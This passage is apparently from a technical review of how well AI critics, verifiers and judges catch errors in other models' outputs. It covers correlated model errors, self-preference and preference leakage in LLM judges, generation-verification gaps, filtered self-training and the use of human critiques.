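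The developer can't tell which of these will happen from the second checker's own recall. A checker that catches 80% of errors, independently of the teacher, would find about 160 of the 200 errors the teacher missed and raise recall to 96%. But another checker with the same 80% recall might catch 780 of the errors the teacher had already found and 20 of the ones it missed.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how far a model's judgments can differ from the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B solved school mathematics problems with known answers, and GPT-4o-mini accepted or rejected each solution without seeing those answers. A stronger model replaced the rejected solutions, and Qwen trained on the replacements.

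GPT-4o-mini judged about 3% of the final answers wrong in every round, but between 14% and 32% were wrong according to the answer key. The training was making Qwen worse, and no measure based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts showed it. This was a single training run, and Qwen learned from corrected answers rather than critiques, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Rajput and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, which they call β. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, β rose from 0.12 for a solver with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, probably because better solvers make subtler mistakes. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 cut β from 0.42 to about 0.05. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. Since it also accepted a few wrong answers, about 9% of all answers were correct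 but rejected.

They argue that a solver trained only on the errors a checker catches will stop improving before its error rate reaches zero. If its initial error rate is q, the remaining error could be as high as about q × β. For example, a solver that starts with 40% of its answers wrong and has a checker with a β of 0.25 could get stuck at 10%. For real language models, this is still a prediction, because none of the team's training runs improved the solver.

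### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

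Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would then choose the same option about 81.3% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is 0.46.

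In one study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of that correlation exists because accurate models resemble one another, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

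Kim and colleagues attribute such bias to judges relying on their own answers. A judge that does so will approve any mistake it would have made itself and reject a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. A student model that surpasses its teacher can therefore be marked down for correct answers.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. If that trend continues, a second checker will help less as models improve.

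Some shared errors may be faults in the questions. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six science questions out of 46 that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models it tested all got wrong, and it lists flawed questions as one possible cause.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often chose a wrong answer anyway.

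These studies mostly compare answers to questions, but two others examine how models check solutions, which is closer to what a critic does. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased toward accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. The more similar a checker's own solutions were to the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, some of the best critics were noticeably worse at judging their own reasoning than at judging other models'.

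### Judges that prefer their own students

A judge can also favor a student model for writing in a familiar style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three teachers compare the students' answers to new questions.

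For two teachers and their students, the leakage score is:

score = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The team averages this over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

The table shows scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. In the last three rows, the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, but was not the same model.

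| Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model whose outputs had trained the writer | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |

The score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair was close to zero. Because the score detects only differences between the two teachers, this may mean that neither was biased or that both were biased toward the same features.

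The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions showed the least leakage.

The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, but 5.2% after training on the teacher's preferences between answers. Most distilled critics learn by supervised fine-tuning, so UltraCM's good ratings from its own teacher, GPT-4, are weak evidence that it finds errors, though Li and colleagues did not test critics.

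### When a student can beat its teacher

A student model doesn't have to inherit all of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher catches 800 of 1,000 flawed answers and misses the other 200 by chance, even though they contain the same kinds of error. A student that learns the general pattern could catch all 1,000. Graded against the teacher's verdicts, it would score only 80% on these answers, lower than a student that copied every mistake.

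If the teacher always misses one kind of error, such as using a theorem without checking a necessary condition, every training example containing that error teaches the student to approve it.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned weaker teacher models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 15 language tasks. They then used the teachers' labels to train student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Students improved most on tasks where their errors had differed most from their teacher's. Training on correct labels would have raised their accuracy to 86.3%, so the teachers' mistakes still limited how much they improved.

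The small teachers had already been trained on the tasks, so their labels contained information that the students lacked. The students also learned from single labels. A written critique gives a student much more to copy, including false reasons, so critics may gain less.

The other reason for optimism is that judging an answer may be easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation-verification gap:

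gap = accuracy of the answers a checker keeps − accuracy of all the answers

The gap is the difference in accuracy between the answers a model keeps after filtering and all the answers it generates. If 60% of all its answers are right and 70% of the ones it keeps are right, the gap is 10 points. In one study, researchers sampled 128 answers per question and had models filter their own answers. They say self-improvement needs answers that vary in quality, a filter that favors the better ones, and training that makes the model reproduce what the filter kept.

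On mathematics problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had almost no gap, or their judgments made the data worse. On factual questions, the gap stayed below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking should be much easier than solving, only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it kept were right.

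Repeating the process brought little further improvement. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, and the models produced a narrower range of answers. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were settling on wrong answers to some questions.

Different ways of asking the same model to check its work caught somewhat different mistakes. On school mathematics, the gap for Qwen-2 72B, meaning how much filtering improved its average answer, was at most 2.5 points with any one method and 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three. A second check can therefore help even when the same model does it. But a filter can improve the average answer and still miss an entire kind of error.

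### Five rounds of self-training

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared filters over five rounds of self-training. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem and was trained on the ones the filter kept. The strictest filter required the right final answer and used a program to recompute the arithmetic, look for contradictory quantities, and reject impossible results such as a negative number of people.

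| Filter | GSM8K after five rounds | MATH-500 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5 | 45.5 |
| None | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Most common answer | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Correct final answer | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Correct answer and checked reasoning | 91.0 | 51.2 |

The reasoning checks removed about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. In the paper's example, a solution gives 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. Accuracy rose through all five rounds with the reasoning checks, but peaked in the second or third round with the answer check alone.

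The unfiltered run is a poor control because it used only one solution per problem, which gave it 7,473 examples in the first round, compared with the 46,836 that passed the answer check. The tests also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, a tight limit for a model that reasons at length, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time. The study used only one small model.

Choosing the most common answer required no answer key, yet it scored 1.8 points higher on MATH-500 than the answer check, a difference of nine problems. So agreement among a model's answers can sometimes be a useful signal, at least on problems the model usually gets right.

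The model neither wrote critiques nor trained on them, so the study doesn't show that critiques improve self-training. It suggests that checking the reasoning as well as the answers produces better training data. But the study used an answer key and a calculator for these checks, and a model judging the reasoning might overlook the same mistakes it makes when solving problems.

### What comes in from outside

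Critique pipelines differ in how much information they get from outside the models.

| Outside information | What it establishes | What may still depend on a model's judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Place and kind of one error | Other errors in the answer | CriticGPT |
| Known answers | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the critique's reasons are true | *Critique to Verify* |
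| Executed code | Whether the program passes its tests | The cause of a failure, and bugs the tests miss | CTRL |
| Human critiques | What a person found wrong, and why | Answers that nobody reviewed | *EnGRICH* |
| None | – | Everything | UltraFeedback |

Any of the first four can reveal an error that the teacher missed. An answer key would immediately show that the teacher was wrong to approve the 200 flawed answers.

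Deleting those 200 critiques would still leave the student with no examples of the errors the critiques missed. A verdict reward could help the student learn to catch these errors, but only if the student finds some of them by itself.

Human judgments have blind spots too. In DeepSeekMath-V2, trained models took over the labeling from experts, so anything the experts consistently overlooked could carry over into the later labels.

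### A small share of human critiques

*EnGRICH*, from October 2026, tests how well a critic can learn to choose the better of two answers when human critiques are limited. All 60,000 training pairs have a label for the better answer, but only 12,000 have a human critique.

Qwen3.7-Max turned the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should make. A smaller model learned to write such lists from the question and the two answers alone, then wrote them for the other 48,000 pairs. A second model scored each critique by the points it matched (m), missed (u) or got wrong (e):

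q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique gets a reward of 0 if it leads to the wrong choice and 1 + 0.5q if it leads to the right one. For example, if a critique leads to the right choice, matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong, q is 0.67 and the reward is 1.33.

The researchers also kept training the model that wrote the lists. They rewarded it when critiques that led to the right choice scored higher on its lists.

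The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of choosing the better answer.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Copying the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Copying the human critiques made Qwen3-4B slightly worse. Using them to decide what a good critique should mention worked much better.

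The extension to the other 48,000 pairs was essential. When the researchers applied the lists only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average was 67.4, the same as with no human critiques. When they stopped training the list writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the average was 66.7. The benefit therefore depended on a model applying people's standards to new answers, guided by the labels.

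Gemma's critiques improved as well as its choices. Adding the reward for matching points lowered the share of correct choices whose critique agreed poorly with the human one from 25.8% to 17.1%. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques, so this result still relies on a model's judgment.

Other evidence depends less on models' judgments. Several of the seven tests use human preferences, and Qwen3-4B improved more on two collections from other sources than on the one that supplied the human critiques. The researchers used the Gemma critics to train a solver and tested it on IFEval, where a program scores the answers. The solver scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the critic rewarded only for right choices, and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH's critic.

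### Tasks with no outside check

Developers can't check a model's judgment of a legal argument or a business plan against an answer key or by running a test. They can still plant errors, for example by removing a necessary premise from a sound argument, but these may not resemble the errors that models make naturally. Otherwise, they need people to check at least a sample of the judgments.

The sample must include answers that the teacher approved. Suppose the 1,000 flawed answers are part of a set of 5,000, and the teacher raises no false alarms. It approves 4,200 answers, of which 200 are flawed. If experts read 400 of the approved answers at random and catch every flaw, they will find about 19. They could then estimate the teacher's recall at between 72% and 86%. A sample of 50 would contain only two or three flawed answers, too few to show what kinds of error the teacher misses.

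The same sample can help a developer choose a second checker. The best one catches the most errors the teacher missed without raising too many false alarms, even if another has higher overall accuracy. Li and colleagues also used a held-out set to correct a judge's bias toward related models, which reduced their measure of that bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

People should label the final test without help from the filter. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) trained an image-reading model on its own past failures. Of 100 failures examined before filtering, 37 had wrong labels. Training on unfiltered failures lowered the model's score on the final test from 87.4% to 80.8%. The version trained on filtered failures scored 11.6 points higher than the unfiltered version. Because the filter had no part in labeling this test, the result is good evidence that filtering helped.

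Human reviewers miss errors too, and a persuasive critique can mislead them, as the clinicians in FindTheFlaws showed. If both the models and the experts overlook a flaw in a legal argument, neither the training data nor the test will include it, and the developer may learn of it only when a court rejects the argument.
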